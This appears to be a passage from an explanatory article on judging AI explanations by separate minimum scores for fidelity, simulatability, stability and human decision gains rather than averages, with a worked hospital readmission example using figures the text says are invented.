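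An average also depends on arbitrary units. A gain of seven percentage points in the share of decisions people get right is large for the experiments on human utility, but as 0.07 it would add little to an average that includes a comprehensiveness of 0.80.

Evaluations have found strengths and weaknesses that an average would hide. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tests models on clinical questions, MiniMax was highly consistent but not very faithful. DeepSeek did best on whether the reasons it cited affected its answer, but was weaker on another measure. Of the symptoms that models cited, 19.2% had driven the answer, compared with 31.8% of the anatomical findings. A hospital that wants to know whether to trust the cited reasons needs these figures separately.

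Researchers can average repeated measurements of the same claim, such as results from several random seeds or prompt wordings, as long as they also report the range. Scores that measure different requirements should each have a minimum. In the four-word model, a minimum of 0.7 on both scores would reject both two-word rationales and accept *a*, *b* and *c* together, with scores of 1.0 and 0.8.

Minimums also have drawbacks. The exact threshold is always somewhat arbitrary, and a result of 0.69 is not meaningfully worse than 0.71. Each additional requirement also makes a good explanation more likely to fail through measurement error. If each of five independent tests wrongly rejects a good explanation 10% of the time, only 59% of good explanations will pass all five. It is therefore better to choose a few minimums before seeing the results, limit them to what the intended use requires, and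 report the uncertainty of each score.

### What to report for each use

Sun argues that no single form of explanation or evaluation score is enough for all tasks. The minimums should therefore depend on what people will use the explanation for.

Auditing a model requires minimum scores for fidelity, for simulatability on inputs where rival explanations predict different outputs, and for stability between similar cases. For written reasoning, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* recommends supplementing planted-hint tests with tests that alter the reasoning or trace its effect on the answer.

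A rationale with perfect fidelity can still omit the factor an auditor is looking for. Suppose the word *a* reveals an applicant's sex. A rationale of *b*, *c* and *d* omits *a*, yet has a sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.8, the highest values possible in this model. Deleting only *a* from the full input would not reveal its influence either, but if *c* or *d* is missing, deleting *a* lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. Auditors should therefore directly test any factor they suspect, using inputs that differ in the other factors.

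When explanations are used to improve a model's answers, developers should set a minimum for the accuracy gain on new questions, measured against the same prompt without explanations and against one with filler of the same length in their place. They should check for label leakage and report how many correct answers became wrong. They do not need a minimum for fidelity, since insufficient rationales can raise accuracy, but without one they should not present the explanations as the model's reasons.

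**Supporting a person's decision.** The main requirement is that people make more correct decisions with the explanation than with the answer alone, in tests where the model is wrong about as often as it will be in practice. It also makes sense to set a separate limit on overreliance and to report how much time people need. If users will take the explanation to be the model's actual reason, as with a credit refusal, it must also meet a minimum standard of fidelity.

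Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will soon need to return. One explanation highlights four entries in the patient's record. The other is a paragraph by a language model that combines some entries with medical knowledge. Its fidelity scores use only the entries it cites. All the figures are invented:

| Measure | Highlighted entries | Written paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.85 | 0.40 |
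| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Normalised simulatability gain | 30% | 12% |
| Change in doctors' correct decisions | +1 point | +7 points |
| Change in wrong predictions that doctors accept | 0 points | -4 points |
| Change in a second model's accuracy | +1 point | +6 points |
| Nearly identical patients who get the same reasons | 90% | 75% |

An auditor might require at least 0.70 on both fidelity scores, a simulatability gain of 20%, and the same reasons for 80% of nearly identical patients. Only the highlights meet all these requirements. A team that wants the second model to answer better, and requires a gain of three points, would choose the paragraph.

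For the doctors, the hospital might require three more correct decisions in a hundred, no increase in the wrong predictions they accept, and the same reasons for 70% of nearly identical patients. Only the paragraph meets all three requirements. But if the hospital tells doctors that the explanation gives the model's own reasons, it should add the auditor's minimum for fidelity, and neither explanation would then meet every requirement. The hospital could show the paragraph as medical background and the highlights as the basis of the prediction. It would then have to test them together, because doctors who read a convincing paragraph may stop looking at the highlights.
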